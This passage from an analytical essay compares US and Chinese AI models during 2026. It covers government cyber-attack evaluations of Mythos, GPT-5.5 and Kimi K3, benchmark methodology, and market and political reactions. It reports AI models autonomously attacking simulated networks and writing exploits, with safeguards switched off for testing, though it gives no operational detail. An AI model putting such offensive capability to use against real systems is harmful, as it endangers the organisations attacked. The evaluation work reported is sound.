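A few weeks later UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well. UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

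| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 | about 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

A completed attack is an all-or-nothing result, which makes small improvements look large. If a model had the same chance of success at every step, it would need

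0.3^(1/32) = 96.3%

per step to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to complete 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a slightly more reliable model could complete twice as many attacks.

Ten attempts each is also a small sample. Together, the two versions of Mythos completed nine attacks in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer version would still have got six or more of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. The completions on this network are therefore only moderate evidence that the newer version was better. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, strengthens the case.

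### What the tests left open

UK AISI's report made it unreasonable to dismiss Mythos as mere publicity. The institute, a government laboratory with no product to sell, had watched the model carry out a long attack without human help. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

The test did not establish whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools that companies normally install, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But Mythos was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the test may have understated what an attacker with more money could do.

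UK AISI also didn't test the claim that had attracted the most attention, that Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities in the world's main operating systems and browsers. Later reports from partners were better evidence on that. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), on 2 June, Anthropic put the partners' total at more than 10,000 serious flaws. That total makes Anthropic's original figure of "thousands" credible, but doesn't show that the partners needed Mythos to find the flaws.

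Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on 11 June and separated two skills that Anthropic had combined. It found a large improvement in writing exploits. It merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). On one harder benchmark, Mythos took full control of the target program with 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two.

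Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and any good model would find more flaws if people spent far more on looking. Nobody had published a test in which an older model searched the same real software with the same budget. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advantages of Mythos were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

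In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security specialist Phil Venables said companies that panicked because they could not get Mythos ran an ordinary model on their code and "freaked out anyway" at how many vulnerabilities it found. Carlini and colleagues had themselves advised companies to start with the models they could already buy.

It was still unclear whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 seemed comparable to Mythos and was already generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. By mid-September, reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

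The sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that the alarm was excessive. Anthropic could answer that GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits, and that the partners had used the time to fix their software. As with the surprise attacks Betts wrote about, a warning that leads people to protect themselves can later look like a false alarm.

Companies could act without settling this. A company that checked and repaired its software because of an exaggerated announcement still had safer software afterward, so a false alarm did it little harm. Newport's advice to wait for independent tests makes more sense for a newspaper deciding what to print than for a bank deciding whether to look for security flaws in its systems.

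### Chinese judgements

Observers in China had even less information than OpenAI did, because Anthropic does not offer its models there. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected Chinese reactions from the first days and found few people who openly doubted Anthropic's claims, even though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is well known for his hostility to the Chinese government. It described the mood as close to "slightly-grudging esteem".

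Chinese programmers already used and liked Anthropic's coding tool, which probably made the company's claims about Mythos more credible. In 1957 American analysts likewise took Soviet missile announcements seriously because earlier ones had proved accurate.

Many of the commentators distrusted Anthropic's motives but did not doubt the model's capabilities. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, wrote that "collecting protection money makes money too". The joke only works if Mythos is a real threat. A security researcher told another outlet that if everything in Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in the field "should just jump into a river". The researcher said this was hyperbole, but thought Anthropic was sensible to let large companies prepare first.

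The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China were the most worried. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software as American ones. Anthropic's partners could learn about flaws in that software early and fix their own systems, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves.

The later statements came from more senior people.

| Date | Speaker | Judgement |
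|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Li Yan, China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Mythos makes technological self-reliance more urgent |
| 24 June | Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 | China needs its own equivalent |
| August | Unnamed officials | The United States might use Mythos as a weapon |
| September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Such models threaten critical infrastructure |

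Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, treated the model's abilities as established and focused on their political consequences. Zhou went further, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster, according to Shen (2026) in *Mutually assured disruption?*. He wanted a Chinese version as a deterrent, because American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems while China had no access to it. The British tests did not measure anything close to a hundredfold gain, and Zhou's company sells security software, so he had much the same motive to exaggerate as Anthropic.

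The account of the officials' anxiety is second-hand. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, citing unnamed people, that the officials feared Mythos could be used for attacks and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary work. The report appeared shortly before talks with the United States, when officials may have wanted to publicise a grievance.

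Chen's warning is firmer evidence, because he published it under his own name in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, writes that Chen cited Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China. He described systems that can carry out complex attacks automatically, which was close to what UK AISI had found, at least for poorly defended networks.

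Most of the journalists, analysts and engineers quoted in China in April took Mythos seriously at once. The tone became more alarmed over the summer largely because security officials had begun to speak, so the later alarm doesn't show that China had dismissed the model in April. Officials may have doubted the claims privately in the spring, but that would be a guess. The best-known open dismissals came from LeCun and other Western critics, who could have read UK AISI's results within weeks.

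### How laboratories judge each other's models

A laboratory can test a rival's released model on private tasks, measure its speed and compare its price. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's employees could use it immediately. Altman publicly called it a great model, and about two weeks later he declared a "code red", telling staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects.

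He responded very differently to Mythos, but the lack of public access explains only part of the difference. Because the public could not use Mythos, it could not immediately take users from ChatGPT as Gemini 3 could. Mocking Mythos in public was also safer, since few listeners could try it and disagree.

A laboratory judging a rival's unreleased model has to combine weaker evidence. It can read the developer's own test results and look for omissions, such as the missing browser defences. It can also wait for customers' reports, as with Firefox and curl, and draw on its own research. If OpenAI was finishing a similar model in early April, Altman had good reason to think that Anthropic's claims were at least possible, whatever he thought of the marketing.

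Chinese laboratories were in a worse position. Founder Park predicted that if the leading companies stopped selling their best models, followers would no longer be able to distill those models and would find it harder even to learn how they worked. A follower might then underestimate the leader because the best model it could test was an old one.

Outside tests that give competing models the same tasks can partly replace direct access to a rival's model. UK AISI's results let OpenAI compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos without using Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows how people read the comparison, and each model had in fact completed about 22 steps.

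But UK AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger, and some of the first benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. Anyone at OpenAI who took the first results as final would have thought the company had caught up, but Epoch AI estimated that it was still about four months behind in writing exploits.

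## DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026: measuring the gap

On 24 April 2026, two and a half weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro. Anyone could test it, but people still disagreed about how far it trailed the best American models. DeepSeek said three to six months, though on its own benchmark scores V4 Pro was about level with American models that were roughly two months old. The US government's testers put it about eight months behind. All three estimates can be honest, because the testers chose different tasks and scores can be converted into months in several ways.

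### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gives both scores. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17 and tied on one. Many of the losses were tiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, V4 scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

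The text of the report is more modest. On reasoning tests, V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were then about five months old, but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. DeepSeek concluded that V4 trailed the leaders by "approximately 3 to 6 months", which is a little more pessimistic than the release dates imply.

DeepSeek also tested V4 on 30 coding tasks from its engineers' work. V4 solved 67% and Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70%, a difference of one task.

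DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own lag, so its statement is good evidence that the gap was at least three months, but much weaker evidence that it was no more than six. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said "we think it feels further". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted that the reaction was more muted than for R1, and found no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

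### How the US government scored V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published test results for Chinese models since September 2025, and released its evaluation of V4 on 1 May 2026. It ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It then tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

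A plain average of the nine scores would treat an extra point on an easy test like an extra point on a hard one. CAISI instead used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by looking for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. To compare models over time, CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

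It then converted the abilities to Elo points, the units of chess ratings. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the day before V4, scored 1260. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. On the standard Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiply them by

10^(460/400) = 14.1.

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14.1 to 1, and it solves the task 14.1 / 15.1 = 93% of the time. CAISI's rounded rule, that 200 points triple the odds, gives a 12.5-fold difference and still about 93%.

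The same gap in ability can produce a large or small gap in scores.

| V4 solves | GPT-5.5 solves | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

An easy benchmark can therefore make two very different models look almost equal.

The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't describe one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also point out that the standard tools were built for human exams, while AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions. CAISI's margin of error for V4, plus or minus 28 points, probably doesn't cover these problems.

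### From points to months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

This backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, so newer American models don't change it. V4 was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 and 460 behind GPT-5.5, but the date when an American model first reached 800 is the same either way.

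Another method divides the gap in points by the monthly rate of progress. The pseudonymous tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, read the values off CAISI's chart and found that the two countries' lines rise at about the same rate. The Chinese line rose from about 150 for R1 in January 2025 to 800 for V4, or 43 points a month. At that rate, the 460-point gap equals almost 11 months. The statistical error of 28 points equals less than one month, so the choice of method affects the estimate much more than the statistical error does.

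### Epoch AI's index and users' preferences

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a formula similar to CAISI's. It also estimates how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 150. The data come from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports.

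On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models from any country since January 2026. Epoch AI's figure the previous October had been three months. The seven-month and four-month averages cover different models and periods, so they don't show that China had nearly halved its lag.

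The conversion to months is uncertain here too. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out four days before V4 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, was five months older than K2.6, while GPT-5, at 150, was more than eight months older. American models must have passed K2.6's level at some point between those two releases. Alternatively, K2.6 was 6.6 points behind GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is

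6.6 / 14 × 12 = 5.7 months.

By the same calculation, the average 8-point gap that Edwards and Emberson reported would equal a lag of nearly seven months, although they put the average lag at four months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends comparing fitted trend lines, because taking the next model above or below biases the answer. The choice of index can matter even more. For Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on one by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks.

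The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field published that April, compared the countries by users' preferences. People see two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 Elo points, so the odds that a user prefers it are

10^(39/400) = 1.25 to 1,

and it wins about 56% of comparisons. The formula is the one CAISI used, but here winning means pleasing a user, whereas in CAISI's tests it means solving a task. Both models can probably answer most everyday questions well, and users may also reward style. A lead of 39 points in preference is therefore compatible with a lead of 460 on hard tasks.

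### The tests that decided the result

V4's scores in CAISI's evaluation were uneven.

| Benchmark | V4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
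| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | not given | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, three benchmarks for which DeepSeek had not reported scores. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six.

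Two of those three are held-out benchmarks. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used questions that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the public internet, though some outside companies may have seen them. For the hacking test, CAISI selected 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. CAISI ran the model on only some of them and used those results to estimate V4's score on the full set.

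These three benchmarks also count for a lot in the total. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The hacking and abstract-reasoning tests are each alone in their domains and PortBench is half of software engineering, so together they make up

1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 1/2

of the weight on the benchmarks V4 took. If all nine had counted equally, they would have made up a third, and V4 would probably have looked better. Equal weights for domains are a reasonable choice, since otherwise three nearly identical mathematics contests would count three times as much as hacking.

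An earlier evaluation shows how much the overall result depends on these tests. In December 2025 CAISI published results for another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, alongside scores for GPT-5. GPT-5 fixed 63% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and scored 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. V4 later beat GPT-5's scores on all three, yet CAISI judged V4 and GPT-5 about equal overall. The settings may have changed between the evaluations, but the harder tests probably account for much of the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking was similarly uneven. It nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge exam, 89.3% to 89.8%, but scored only 40% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

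One possible explanation is that Chinese developers train their models for the public benchmarks. V4 fell from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. Either both models were tuned to the public test, or PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones, and these scores can't show which.

V4's relative strength also depends on the type of work. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that in a blind comparison on 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges rated V4 as good as or better than Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. DeepSeek designed the test, but Chinese office work is a reasonable priority for a Chinese company, and CAISI's suite does not cover it.

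### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, compares the two types of test across nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

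For the latest models, the gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. An analysis of Chinese open-weight models alone gave similar results. The two ranges are close to DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates for V4, respectively.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, benchmark scores | V4 | about 2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, text | V4, on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
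| CAISI | V4 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly faulty. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics benchmarks and can see most of its problems. The private benchmarks also cover different skills from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category are private, for example, so some of the difference may come from subject matter rather than secrecy.

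Other biases make the gap look too small. The study suggests that developers of open models train on tasks resembling the public tests. It adds, as speculation, that the gap in real work is probably larger than even the private benchmarks indicate. Epoch AI similarly says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make its own index understate the gap. Anyone who had only public scores in April 2026 should probably have added a few months to the lag those scores implied.

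### An interested tester

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". A finding that China lags far behind would support the Commerce Department's case that its export controls work, as would a low estimate of Huawei's chip output. CAISI also tests how often Chinese models agree with the Communist Party's talking points, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists among CAISI's work a paper on DeepSeek's models advancing the party's narratives. The critics' strongest point is that outsiders can't rerun PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 did worst.

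CAISI answers that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose any because of the results. If so, it could not have dropped the tests on which V4 did well, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish. But benchmarks chosen in advance can still favor one side. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand, as Anthropic did with its bug reports, would at least let outsiders confirm the commitment.

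CAISI did publish results that favoured V4. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and reported mathematics scores close to the best American ones. It also compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* also support an eight-month gap. Most of them come from organisations outside the government, but ARC-AGI-2 is also in CAISI's suite, so the two results are not fully independent. CAISI's interest in finding a long lag is a good reason to check its estimate, but the available checks mostly agree with it.

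### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but companies finish models some time before they release them. The gap in development is therefore

gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If OpenAI had held GPT-5 for three months before releasing it, and DeepSeek had held V4 for one month, an eight-month gap between releases would mean a gap of 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 months in development. These delays are invented, because companies seldom publish the real ones.

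Mythos shows how long the leader can use a model internally before announcing it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, puts the gap at under two months among released models, but at about six months when it counts Mythos's internal use.

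The post combines two questions. The first is how long ago American models reached V4's level. Mythos doesn't affect the answer, since American models had passed that level months before Mythos existed. The second is how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model, and Mythos does affect that. scaling01 estimated that Mythos would score 161 on Epoch AI's index and that the Chinese trend would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. This forecast relies on a short trend and an estimated score, so it is much less certain than an answer to the first question.

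Chinese organisations may also have better models than the public has seen. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". China's shortage of advanced chips makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but a company could still hold back a model a few months ahead of V4.

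### How much the lag matters, and later estimates

The Cipher Brief argued that a lead of three to six months means little militarily, because armed forces take years to put AI to use. But the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the United States could have good discussions about AI with China "because we are in the lead".

The difference between three months and eight matters more in computer security. How far open-weight models lag in hacking gives a rough idea of how long defenders, such as Anthropic's partners, have to fix their software before anyone can download a model like Mythos. Hacking was among V4's weakest subjects in CAISI's tests, so DeepSeek's overall estimate would probably have understated that time.

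Later estimates appear to conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

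A gap of 3% and a lag of nine months can both be accurate. On the scale CAISI used, a 460-point lead equals 43 percentage points when the weaker model scores 50%, but only 3 when it scores 97%. A shrinking percentage gap may therefore mean that Chinese developers are catching up, or only that both countries' models are nearing full marks on the same tests.

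## Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which developers immediately ranked first in the world at building web pages. The next day the news site Axios declared that China had erased America's lead in AI. A week later British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking, and the US commerce secretary cited the report as evidence that the United States still led. Axios relied heavily on a coding ranking and the commerce secretary on a hacking test, but both drew conclusions about the whole model.

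### What Moonshot claimed

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's own services. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July and published them that day.

Moonshot AI wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 "still trails" two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with both. Fable 5 had come out in June and Sol only a week before K3.

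Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot still said that K3 trailed Sol. Like DeepSeek with V4, it claimed less than its own figures supported. Its statement was probably more accurate than those figures. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or agent tasks (jobs that a model carries out in many steps). None covered hacking, very long documents or advanced mathematics.

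### First place in a coding ranking

The ranking that impressed people most came from Arena, a company that asks developers to compare two models' work without knowing which model made which. In its test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

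Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists K3 at 1,678 Elo points and Fable 5 at 1,634, a gap so small that K3 would win only about 56% of comparisons between the two. That spring, the best American model had led the best Chinese one by a similar margin in users' general preferences, and few people thought that lead was decisive.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also cited Arena's broader ranking of text answers, in which K3 ranked above Opus 4.8. The article contrasted these results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

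Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report on 18 July titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and Sol, gave that conclusion some support. A few days later, Fedasiuk said in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on", though he may have meant American policy rather than the size of the gap.

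Others were suspicious of the scores. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*) that K3 was somewhat brittle, and that Moonshot might have tuned it to the benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other things. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but scaling01 had some evidence for the same doubt. In early results from Epoch AI, K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

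### The fall in share prices

Shares fell as K3 came out, and the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek's R1, as O'Brien reported. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, tested that comparison in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) by looking at prices over a few days around each event.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
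|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. In 2025 Nvidia fell furthest, because investors thought R1 had made AI much cheaper to build. In 2026 the biggest losers were MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. Moonshot had not claimed that K3 was cheap to train, and it charged much more for K3 than most Chinese developers did for their models. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its tests on K3, compared with $3,443 on Sol and $5,631 on Fable 5, but only $712 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga therefore reads the K3 release as news that another company could supply a model near the frontier,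 which hurt companies selling similar models the most.

If that reading is right, investors drew a more sensible conclusion than they had in January 2025. Since then, they had also seen that cheaper AI did not reduce demand for chips, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year. But K3 may not have caused much of the fall. Over the same days, companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely, and the United States and Iran resumed fighting. Taboga did not try to separate the effects of these events.

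### The government test

A week after the launch, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network that UK AISI had used for Mythos.

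The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact scores for ExploitBench.

| | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

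The result on the last stage was unlikely to be bad luck. If K3 could get that far with 10% of such flaws, and each attempt were independent, it would still have failed on all 41 only

0.9^41 = 1.3%

of the time. The leading models managed about half.

K3 was less far behind in time than these scores suggest. Taking full control of the browser engine was very new even for American models. Epoch AI had reported in June that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, succeeded with only one or two of 41 known flaws, apparently the same set used to test K3. K3's zero therefore puts it well behind Mythos, but perhaps only slightly behind OpenAI's best model on sale three months earlier. On the simulated network, K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that UK AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and this implies a lag of about five months.

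The testers called their work preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. They had no results for mathematics, science or ordinary programming. By contrast, CAISI had assessed the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

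The network test may also have been somewhat unfair to K3, because it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and K3 could reach that limit sooner than its rivals. Taboga notes that K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, twice as many as the median model.

The comparison is also a poor guide to what a criminal could have done with each model that July. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get the versions with safeguards. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

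### Verdicts on the whole model

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, posted that the report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States still led in frontier AI. He was right about K3, and Moonshot had said the same a week earlier, but a hacking test could not establish this, because K3 could have failed every task and still been the best model in the world at mathematics or law.

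The claim that China had erased America's lead had the same weakness. The developers voting on Arena were judging web pages, so their votes were good evidence that K3 made attractive ones, but not of whether it could solve a research problem or move through a computer network. The text ranking was broader, but it also measures what users like.

Chris McGuire, the former official who had estimated Huawei's chip output, was more careful. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview on 31 July, he said the joint test implied that K3 was about six months behind in hacking, though the test report gives no figure in months. He put China's overall lag at six to eight months. He also said Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but Moonshot's announcement had said K3 trailed them.

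| Judgement of K3 | Main evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | K3's published performance | weeks |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Mostly coding and agent tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | A wider range, including mathematics | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Simulated network | Similar result to Opus 4.6 | about 5 months |
| McGuire | Hacking test and other evidence | 6 to 8 months |
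| FrontierMath | Worse than GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months |

The short estimates of the gap mostly reflect the work that Moonshot had emphasised, and the long ones reflect hacking and mathematics, which its launch post had left out. The short estimates were more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant, but for a government worried about cyberattacks or scientific research, the gap was probably closer to half a year. This was still shorter than the eight months CAISI had estimated for V4 in the spring, though the methods differ too much to say how much the gap had narrowed.

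### How distillation works

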